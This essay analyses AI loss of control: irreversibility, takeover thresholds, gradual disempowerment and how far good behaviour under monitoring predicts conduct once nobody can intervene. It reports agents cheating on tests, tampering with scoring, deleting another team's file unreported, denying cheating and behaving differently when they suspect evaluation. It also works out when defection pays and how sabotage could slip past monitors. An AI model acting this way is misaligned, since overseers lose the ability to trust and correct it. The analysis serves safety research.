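Permanence also changes how small risks add up. Suppose agents get 1,000 opportunities to defect, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leading to a successful defection. If people can undo the damage, they should expect one incident, which they repair before carrying on. If a single success would end their corrective power, the chance of losing it at some point is

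$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

After 5,000 opportunities, the risk is over 99%. To keep it at 1% over the first 1,000, people would have to cut the chance per opportunity to about one in 100,000.

The chance of permanent loss depends heavily on whether agents act independently. Many agents may be copies of one model and share its motives. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that the model would take every opportunity and a 99.9% chance that it would take none, so the chance of permanent loss is 0.1% however many opportunities arise. The true figure probably lies between this and the figure for fully independent agents. Developers may also learn from a failed attempt and fix the problem before the next one.

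In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Suppose a system that works today has a chance $p$ of breaking by tomorrow, and a broken one has a chance $q$ of being back in service by tomorrow. In the long run, it will be broken for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $q$ is 50%, the system is broken 0.2% of the time. If $q$ falls to 1%, it is broken 9% of the time. If $q$ is 0, the broken state is absorbing, and the system will eventually break and stay broken for any nonzero $p$, however small.

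Stix and colleagues describe a related danger they call a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches it once AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if something, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, triggers it. They think society will probably reach this state unless people manage the pressures toward it, and that people would then have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely. The calculation above suggests this would be hard, because even a low yearly risk becomes substantial over enough years.

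### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting. If officials preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, when they know more about what it is worth, but if they log it now, they can no longer choose to preserve it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

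Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. Let $B_0$ be the future benefit of preserving the forest and $B_1$ the future benefit of logging it, both uncertain for now. The option value is the gain from choosing after the facts are in:

$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]) \ge 0$$

The value of knowing the facts before choosing is never negative, because someone who knows them can always do at least as well as someone who chooses based on averages. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, used the averages.

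Suppose a hospital could hand its medicine ordering to an agent under an arrangement it could never cancel. This would save $2 million in the first year. By the end of that year, the hospital would know whether such agents are reliable, if only from watching other hospitals. There is a 60% chance that they are reliable, in which case the arrangement would be worth another $10 million, and a 40% chance that they aren't, in which case it would cost $10 million.

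| Decision now | First year | Later years, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over permanently | $2 million | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 million | $4 million |
| Wait, then decide | $0 | 0.6 × 10 = $6 million | $6 million |
| Hand over, with the right to cancel | $2 million | 0.6 × 10 = $6 million | $8 million |

A planner who used averages would value waiting at only $2 million and would hand over control permanently. That calculation leaves out the option value, which is $4 million. The hospital does best if it can use the agent now and still cancel, so this is a stronger argument for keeping control than for delay.

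Waiting has this value only if people can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD notes. The result above covers an all-or-nothing choice and may not hold when people can commit a little at a time. Sunstein adds that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. For example, if a hospital waits to deploy a good agent, patients may die whom the agent would have saved.

He also describes a second meaning of irreversibility that option value doesn't cover. When people mourn an extinct species, they mourn the loss of something unique that no sum of money could make up for. Corrective power seems to matter in both senses. Losing it would rule out all the later choices that depend on it, and many people would object to losing control of their future even if a machine ran things well.

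Waiting can have option value for an agent too. If a failed attempt would lead developers to retrain it, an agent with a 65% chance of success today may prefer to wait for a 90% chance next year.

### Carlsmith's first critical tries

People who worry about AI takeover often say that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* examines what this means. In a loose sense, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water is poisoned, the drinker won't survive to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. The phrase is alarming only if failure is both final and reasonably likely.

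People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough from lower-stakes tests. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI is that we may not be able to learn enough this way, for instance because a system might behave well until the stakes are real.

He ties the first critical try to the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they would succeed if they tried to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because limits on what the systems can do no longer protect them.

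| Type of advantage | What would be enough to disempower people | How hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from others | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents agrees to try and acts together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because blocking communication between agents doesn't prevent it |
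| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share the same goals for the world. Ten thousand copies could therefore have a unilateral advantage.

The second type arises partly from attempts to prevent the first. If the only way to stop a very capable hacking agent is to have other capable agents defend the network, no single agent can take over, but all of them together might. They would still need to coordinate, so Carlsmith suggests limiting their chances to do so, though he doubts this would work on highly superintelligent agents. Tools that are not agents could also help defend the network.

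In the third and fourth types, timing matters most. If one agent escapes from a laboratory in March and another in September, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but they may not if both escape in the same week. Agents could act at the same time without agreeing to, for example because a war makes success more likely for all of them, or because one agent's visible attempt prompts others to join in. Carlsmith quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects an unrecoverable failure to begin during such a crisis, because recovery would first become impossible then.

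Those who have an advantage don't always use it. Carlsmith notes that some groups of people may already have something like the second type, at least within their own countries. An army could often overthrow its government, but most armies don't. How reassuring this is for AI depends on whether soldiers hold back because of their values or because of other things that AI systems might lack.

### The case for a difference of degree

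The threshold of 0.6 came from assuming that people either keep all their corrective power or lose all of it. Carlsmith says in a footnote that even his own concept is not really binary. An attempt at takeover succeeds with some probability, so successive systems may each be a little more likely to succeed than the last, with no moment at which one of them "gets" a decisive advantage.

Recovery can be a matter of probability as well. Let $\rho$ be the chance that people regain control after a successful attempt, take back the whole gain and impose the penalty. An attempt is then worth

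$$15s(1-\rho) - 5$$

and beats the permitted 4 if $s(1-\rho)$ exceeds 0.6. For an agent with a 90% chance of success, defection pays once $\rho$ falls below one third. Nothing special happens when $\rho$ reaches zero. At 1% the attempt is worth 8.4, and at zero it is worth 8.5. As far as the agent's incentives go, then, those who see only a difference of degree are right. A slim hope of recovery deters it hardly more than none.

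For people, losing the last 1% chance of regaining control can matter more. If they have a 1% chance each year, they will wait 100 years on average, and their descendants will almost certainly be free at some point, whereas with no chance nobody ever will be. Whether that is a difference in kind depends partly on how much one cares about people who will live centuries from now, since someone who cares only about people alive today would see little difference.

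Stix and colleagues also sort loss of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Their lowest category, "deviation", covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

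This vocabulary is useful, but it can't show whether there is a gap between the last two categories. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence, so a harm that scored high on one had to score high on the other. Their chart therefore has no place for a severe disaster that people can stop quickly, or for a comfortable life under systems that nobody can remove. They also left human disempowerment, the clearest example of people losing corrective power without mass death, out of their review because its outcome is so uncertain.

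### Losing control without a takeover

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss may occur without the AI defecting.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most developed account of how people could lose influence over economies and governments. The paper argues that these systems serve people reasonably well today partly because they can't run without human workers and citizens. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, so most people have money to spend, and companies make what they want to buy. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as police and soldiers, who might refuse an order to shoot. If AI systems do this work better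 and more cheaply, strikes and boycotts lose their force and rulers have less reason to listen. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose out to rivals that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks toward nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems put these to more profitable uses. Relative disempowerment could be pleasant enough that few people would resist it.

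They also argue that using one institution to correct another may only shift the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This protects people from the loss of wages, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state later cuts the payments, citizens can't threaten to withhold much.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions, such as waves of disinformation, attacks on power grids and mass unemployment. Society partly recovers from each but becomes more fragile, until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. If each of 50 disruptions lowered a country's capacity to recover by 1%, the country would end up with about 61% of its original capacity, even if it had repaired most of the damage every time.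 Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, is a thought experiment that shows this path makes sense but doesn't show that it is likely.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in government tend to organize, and societies have often changed course when a technology frightened them. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, so the drift could branch, stall or reverse.

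This seems a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default. But conflict could also speed up disempowerment, for instance if governments automate their police to deal with protests. Jedlička's historical evidence also comes from periods when protesters could still stop work or refuse to fight. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this leverage, so a backlash would probably have to come early to succeed.

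Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, mathematically model one part of this process, the loss of human skill. People delegate more work as AI gets better, and they forget skills they don't use. In simulations, a smooth improvement in AI leads to a sudden drop in human capability.

| AI capability (1 = expert human) | Human capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
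| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Having people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. The evidence for the threshold is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to a single observation. In one field, for example, doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks found precancerous growths 21% less often when working without it. Park and colleagues also compared the model with school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but those scores may have fallen for many other reasons.

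Park and colleagues call the state of full dependence "near-absorbing". In their model, human capability $H$ grows through practice at a rate of

$$\alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D)$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $D$ is the share of work that people delegate. From this they estimate that relearning from nothing takes on the order of $100/\alpha$. But learning speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped delegating altogether ($D = 0$), solving the equation gives about $4.6/\alpha$ to get back to half of full capability, which is much faster. What keeps people dependent in this model is mainly that they go on delegating.

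A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a related distinction between processes people can't stop and those they won't stop. A society that could take back control but never chooses to may look the same from outside as one that can't. But the society that could take back control can still correct course, and a scandal or an election might lead it to do so.

Gradual loss also makes ordinary defection more attractive. In the machine-day example, suppose busy staff let the chance of discovery fall from 80% to 50% and the share they take back fall from 90% to 50%. The value of the theft then rises from −1.2 to 5, which is more than asking permission is worth. No agent has done anything decisive, and people could still tighten their supervision, but by then they may rely on the same agents to tell them that tighter supervision is needed.

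### Models that shape their successors

Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he expects alignment to get harder for two main reasons. People will be less able to check what more capable models do, and developers will train models on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward gathering resources and influence. Like many others, he hopes AI systems will by then do much of the alignment research.

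That research could itself become a way to lose control. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model might sabotage safety work and help train a successor that shares its goals instead of the developer's. The model would not need to be able to take over itself, because it could leave that to its successor or to a later model in the same line. The sabotage might be as simple as reversing the sign of an experimental result, which takes so little thought that a monitor reading the model's reasoning might not notice.

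Optimists expect the same chain to work in people's favor. An aligned model can help align the next one, which is less capable than its teacher for most of its training and may acquire good values early. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and thinks it has a reasonable chance of working, but he doubts that the gap between one model and the next will stay small enough. His critics reply that the answer depends on how capability is measured, since the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially while other capability scores have risen roughly in a straight line.

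People's chance of recovering from such sabotage depends on whether each generation makes it harder to find. If developers have a 30% chance of catching it in every generation, they will catch it within ten generations 97% of the time. Suppose instead that each compromised model weakens the tests for the next, so that the chance halves each time, from 30% to 15% to 7.5% and so on. The chance that they ever catch it is only about 49%, and nearly all of that comes from the first four generations.

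In the second case, no single act of sabotage is decisive. After the first generation, the developer could go back to an earlier model and lose a few months of work. After the sixth, it may still have the earlier model but no trustworthy way to tell that it needs to go back. Even if it suspected sabotage and restored the earlier model, it might evaluate that model with tests that compromised models had written. Keeping some tests and expertise entirely independent of the models would help, much as it helps a company to keep a backup under a separate account.

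### The end state and the path to it

Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment in history. Her examples suggest that such a catastrophe can develop gradually. But the path she describes also ends in a collapse from which people can't recover, so she and Ord disagree more about how society gets there than about the end state.

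An irreversible opportunity differs in kind in its end state, where people have no realistic way to regain control. As long as they have one, they can respond after every incident, and an agent has to expect that. Once they have none, they can't deter the system or learn from what went wrong. Not everything that leads to that state differs in kind. The chance of success and the difficulty of recovery can change gradually, and Carlsmith points out that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

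The size of a harm is therefore a poor guide to how close it brings people to losing control. Suppose a faulty agent blacks out a region for a week. People may die, but engineers restart the grid by hand. In another region, agents run the grid for 15 years without an outage, and the last engineers who could run it by hand retire. Nobody is hurt during those years, but no one there will know how to run the grid if the agents ever have to be switched off.

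## What does restraint under recoverable conditions show about irreversible ones?

Suppose AI agents have run a region's power grid for 15 years without an outage. That record shows they can run a grid. But engineers could have overruled them for most of that time, so it shows much less about what the agents would do once nobody could overrule them.

The same gap weakens an intuitive argument: agents mostly do as they are told when companies let them edit files, send messages and spend money, so they would probably also behave if people could no longer stop them or undo what they did. Developers rely on a cautious version of this argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think its current ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It also assesses reversible and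 irreversible threats separately, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who want to halt the race to superintelligence, reject the inference from recoverable conditions to irreversible ones. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into two periods. In the first, "Before", AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist being changed. In the second, "After", one or more systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test safely only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

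*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, describes someone who wants to make their co-worker Bob dictator of their country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he couldn't do during the trial.

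Researchers could give an agent a fake chance to take over to see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect to learn little from this, because a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the systems people need to worry about. An agent that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and understands in detail how it works. Researchers with a good enough theory of how AI minds work might reproduce in the laboratory the internal state that a real opportunity would cause. But nobody could check that theory against the real case beforehand, and the system's successors might work quite differently inside.

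Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newton's mechanics, which made accurate predictions in many fields but would misdirect a spacecraft traveling near the speed of light. The only signs of the problem were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The comparison also helps their critics, because Newton's errors grow smoothly. His formula for momentum is off by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and by 13% at half of it, so physicists who could test intermediate speeds would notice the errors long before the theory became useless. The dispute is largely about whether the behavior of AI systems would change as gradually.

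### How much restraint counts as evidence

Consider two kinds of agent. A dependable agent has motives that would hold it back even if nobody could stop it. A calculating agent behaves only as long as it expects to lose by defecting. Suppose people think each kind is equally likely, and then see an agent pass up a chance to steal computing time. If a dependable agent would show this restraint with probability $a$ and a calculating one with probability $b$, the chance that the agent is dependable becomes

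$$\frac{0.5\,a}{0.5\,a + 0.5\,b} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If staff would almost certainly have noticed the theft and taken the computing time back, a calculating agent would usually have refrained too. With $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.95$, the agent's restraint raises the probability that it is not a calculating agent only from 50% to 51%. If the theft would clearly have benefited the agent, so that a calculating agent would have refrained just 10% of the time, the same restraint raises that probability from 50% to 91%.

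The better a company's backups and monitoring work, the closer $b$ gets to $a$, and the less the company learns about its agent's motives from the agent's good behavior. This isn't a reason to give up those protections, but a company that can undo everything shouldn't take a year without incidents as a sign that it could do without them.

A longer record of restraint may add little evidence. If a calculating agent decided afresh each time, with a 5% chance of defecting, 100 examples of restraint would be strong evidence. But it might instead follow a single policy, such as "behave as long as people can undo what I do". The 5% is then the chance that it follows some other policy, and an agent that shows restraint once will show it every time, so further examples add nothing. The table gives the chance that an agent is dependable after a spotless record, treating dependable agents the same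 way.

| Examples of restraint | If each is independent | If one policy covers them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% |
| 100 | 98% | 51% |

Real agents probably fall between the two columns, because they vary from one run to the next and a calculating one would sometimes misjudge its chances. Still, a thousand code edits under the same monitor may provide little more evidence than one. Observations provide more when they differ in what the agent could gain and how likely it was to keep that gain.

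### Barak's many Bobs

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak finds Yudkowsky and Soares's picture too "binary". He expects no single moment that separates Before from After, because AI capabilities have so far grown exponentially but continuously, and different skills pass human level at different times. He adds that people would also be using AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it.

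Barak replaces the one Bob with many generations of Bobs. The first do an intern's work, and later ones do a senior employee's and manage teams of other Bobs. Eventually one becomes the actual mayor of a town, then runs a province and perhaps a country. For the feared outcome to arrive without warning, every Bob along the way would have to seem perfectly helpful and hide its intentions with complete success while still failing at other tasks. Barak thinks this is highly unlikely. He expects increasingly large failures that developers can learn from, though he accepts that people might explain them away and so have "had many shots and missed them all".

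In terms of the formula, Barak thinks $b$ would be low for the whole series of models, so a clean record across generations would be strong evidence.

One commenter on his review replied that even if failures progress continuously from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, people still have to generalize from the first kind to the second. The machine-day example supports this reply. When a successful theft would leave people unable to respond, attempting it becomes worth more than asking permission once its chance of success passes 60%. Suppose capability grows smoothly, so that this chance is 50% for one model, 55% for the next and 65% for the one after. The first two models would ask permission, just as dependable models would, and the switch to attempting theft would come abruptly with the third.

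Barak's case is stronger if agents differ. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success, but one agent in 300 wrongly believes the chance is above 60%. Among 900 agents, about three would try too early, and there is an 86% chance that all three would fail and give people a clear warning. If all 900 are copies of one model and share the same estimate, probably none would try. Another commenter suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects more powerful systems to come later.

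Warnings could also stop before they are most needed. Suppose misaligned models above capability level $X$ can reliably avoid detection, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level $Y$. Researchers could then catch and study only misaligned models below $X$, but their methods would have to work up to $Y$. The models they caught might also differ in important ways from those that escaped detection. A commenter who describes this scenario assumes that misaligned models would be allies, each willing to let a later one take over. Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over the world and also identify with its successors closely enough to wait for them.

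He seems right that many different models are unlikely to all wait without a single slip. Early failures are therefore likely, but people may not understand them, and the commenter points out that developers may be extremely rushed by then.

### Motives that might carry over

The two kinds of agent are extremes. Someone who has returned lost wallets for 20 years probably does so out of habit or conviction, without checking each time whether anyone is watching, and would probably also return one found on an empty street. Training may likewise give an agent general tendencies, so those that keep it honest in ordinary work might also restrain it in a situation nobody planned for.

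There is some evidence that bad tendencies spread in this way. Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behavior, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If cheating can spread between settings, honesty might too. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the agent would have learned its honesty in settings where it never had a decisive opportunity.

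We can learn more about an agent's inhibition from its restraint when defecting would have been worthwhile despite the risk of being undone. In the machine-day example, the agent could get 4 machine-days by asking. If it leaves another team's 10 machine-days alone, its inhibition must be at least as large as the theft's expected value minus those 4 machine-days.

| Situation | Value of the theft | What restraint implies about inhibition |
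|---|---|---|
| Discovery likely, staff take back 90% | −1.2 | Nothing |
| Discovery unlikely, staff take back 90% | 5.8 | Worth at least 1.8 machine-days |
| Discovery likely, staff take nothing back | 6 | At least 2 |
| Discovery unlikely, staff take nothing back | 8.5 | At least 4.5 |
| Success certain, nobody can respond | 10 | At least 6 |

People could safely observe the first four situations, and the fourth comes fairly close to the fifth. But a real decisive opportunity would offer far more than 10 machine-days, and the table can't show whether the agent's inhibition would grow with the amount it could gain. People's inhibition often does, which is why many employees who would take a pen home from the office would never join a coup. An agent that treats "don't take what isn't yours" as a rule may be no more reluctant to take a lot than a little.

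The calculation also assumes that the agent wanted the machine time, knew the odds and believed that the situation was real.

### Cheating where people could undo it

Some AI agents often cheat on ordinary tasks in safety tests. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on such tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

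*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring software, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary an agent should have respected.

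Acts like this make it less likely that an agent is simply dependable. In the example with two kinds of agent, the dependable kind defects 1% of the time and the calculating kind 5%, so a single defection lowers the probability that the agent is dependable from 50% to 17%.

But frequent cheating doesn't fit an agent that waits for a decisive opportunity either. Such an agent would want to avoid attention, because developers who catch it may retrain it. It might cheat now and then if it thought a perfect record would look suspicious, but that hardly explains a rate of 62.8%. A third kind of agent, an opportunist that takes whatever shortcut is available, fits better.

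Suppose all three kinds are equally likely at first. The dependable agent and the waiting agent each cheat in 1% of runs, and the opportunist in 30%.

| What people observe | Dependable | Waiting | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One run with cheating | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 20 independent runs without cheating | 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

Cheating rates are useful for identifying opportunistic agents, but they can't distinguish dependable agents from those waiting for a decisive opportunity, because both rarely cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate is therefore encouraging about shortcuts, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do with such an opportunity. When Barak asked his readers what evidence from current AI would change their minds, one wanted near-zero failure rates on all safety tests within a model's abilities, including never deleting whole codebases.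 That would be a sensible standard for products, but an agent that is waiting could also meet it.

Opportunists would probably try something before it could succeed, which helps the people overseeing them. They could still do great harm if they came across a decisive opportunity by chance. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the worry that cheating at low stakes points to worse problems at higher stakes. The Anthropic research on cheating learned in training supports this, although Gray Swan's test can't show whether a particular model would go further.

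Some agents may cheat because they don't know a shortcut is forbidden. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this with 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With the basic prompt, 33.0% of attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. A stricter prompt that listed forbidden behavior and warned of automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%. That drop would fit an agent that cares about the rules as well as one that cares about the penalty. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure.

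How an agent behaves afterward may reveal more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. We would expect an agent trying to avoid consequences to deny cheating, but a model that inaccurately describes its own work could also deny it.

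### Agents that suspect a test

Staged tests are the obvious way to observe an agent when defection seems to benefit it. Researchers can build a fake company, leave a password exposed and make discovery look unlikely, and nobody is harmed if the agent uses the password. In the earlier example, restraint in a situation like this raised the chance that the agent was dependable to 91%. That result depends on the agent believing the opportunity was real.

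Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In one of the prerelease tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技.

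An agent may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure of how often such awareness is linked to the model's choices. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examine audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each one. Awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

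These figures come from different tests, but they give an idea of how much a staged opportunity could lose as evidence. Suppose a calculating agent shows restraint 95% of the time when it treats the situation as a test, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it treats a share $q$ of staged opportunities as tests, then

$$b = 0.95\,q + 0.10\,(1-q)$$

| Share of staged opportunities treated as tests | Chance that an agent showing restraint is dependable |
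|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 43% | 68% |
| 96% | 52% |

In the last row, an elaborate test is worth hardly more than watching the agent at work under full supervision.

There is some direct evidence that suspecting a test changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, spent only a couple of days on the experiment, and calls the result very tentative. The result also conflicts with CheatBench, where agents that suspected a test cheated no less than others, though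 Fable 5.2 may differ from the models tested there.

If the result holds up, Fable 5.2's 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's test may understate how often it would cheat in ordinary use, because the model may have recognized some of the scenarios as tests. The same question arises for models newer than Claude Mythos 5, which behaved better when AISI and Anthropic reconstructed the security exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

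An agent that notices a test isn't necessarily calculating. A dependable agent may notice tests just as often and behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles.

An agent's bad behavior is still evidence about its motives when it suspects a test, such as when it attacks a company that it thinks is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the AISI exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend treating such misbehavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.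 An agent's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from good behavior more than the evidence from bad behavior.

### Observations that would tell more

A better experiment would give the same agent the same task with and without obvious signs that it is being tested. Cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model's behavior stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A large difference between the two versions would show that the agent's behavior in tests is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. A small difference would be reassuring only if the agent did not suspect a test in the second version, and a model that considers that possibility 96% of the time leaves few unsuspecting runs to compare.

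An agent's ordinary work may be better evidence than a test, because none of it is staged. A company could search its records for occasions when the agent found a password or an unguarded budget, had a use for it and was unlikely to be caught. Such occasions are rare, and the company would have to judge afterward what the agent knew at the time. But a few dozen would probably reveal more about the agent's motives than a million routine edits that someone could easily have reverted.

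Researchers could also look at why an agent held back. Its restraint is weak evidence if its internal activity shows that it weighed the chance of getting caught, and stronger evidence if there is no sign of this. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies here, because interpreting that activity requires a theory of how the model thinks. The commenter who wanted failure rates near zero named a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, as an alternative, which suggests how far off such a theory is.

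Researchers can check a detection method without a complete theory by deliberately training some models to be calculating and seeing whether the method finds them. Anthropic's Risk Report already draws on the company's experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models. Suppose a method flags 80% of the planted calculating models and wrongly flags 5% of dependable ones. If it doesn't flag a new model that people had thought equally likely to be either, the chance that the model is dependable rises from 50% to

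$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.20} \approx 83\%$$

Planted models may be easier to find than ones that became calculating on their own, so the true detection rate could be lower. Repeating the exercise with each generation would be a fair test of Barak's expectation of continuity. If the method found 80% of the planted models in one generation, 70% in the next and 50% in the third, developers would have reason to think models were approaching the level at which they can hide, even if none had yet done anything wrong.
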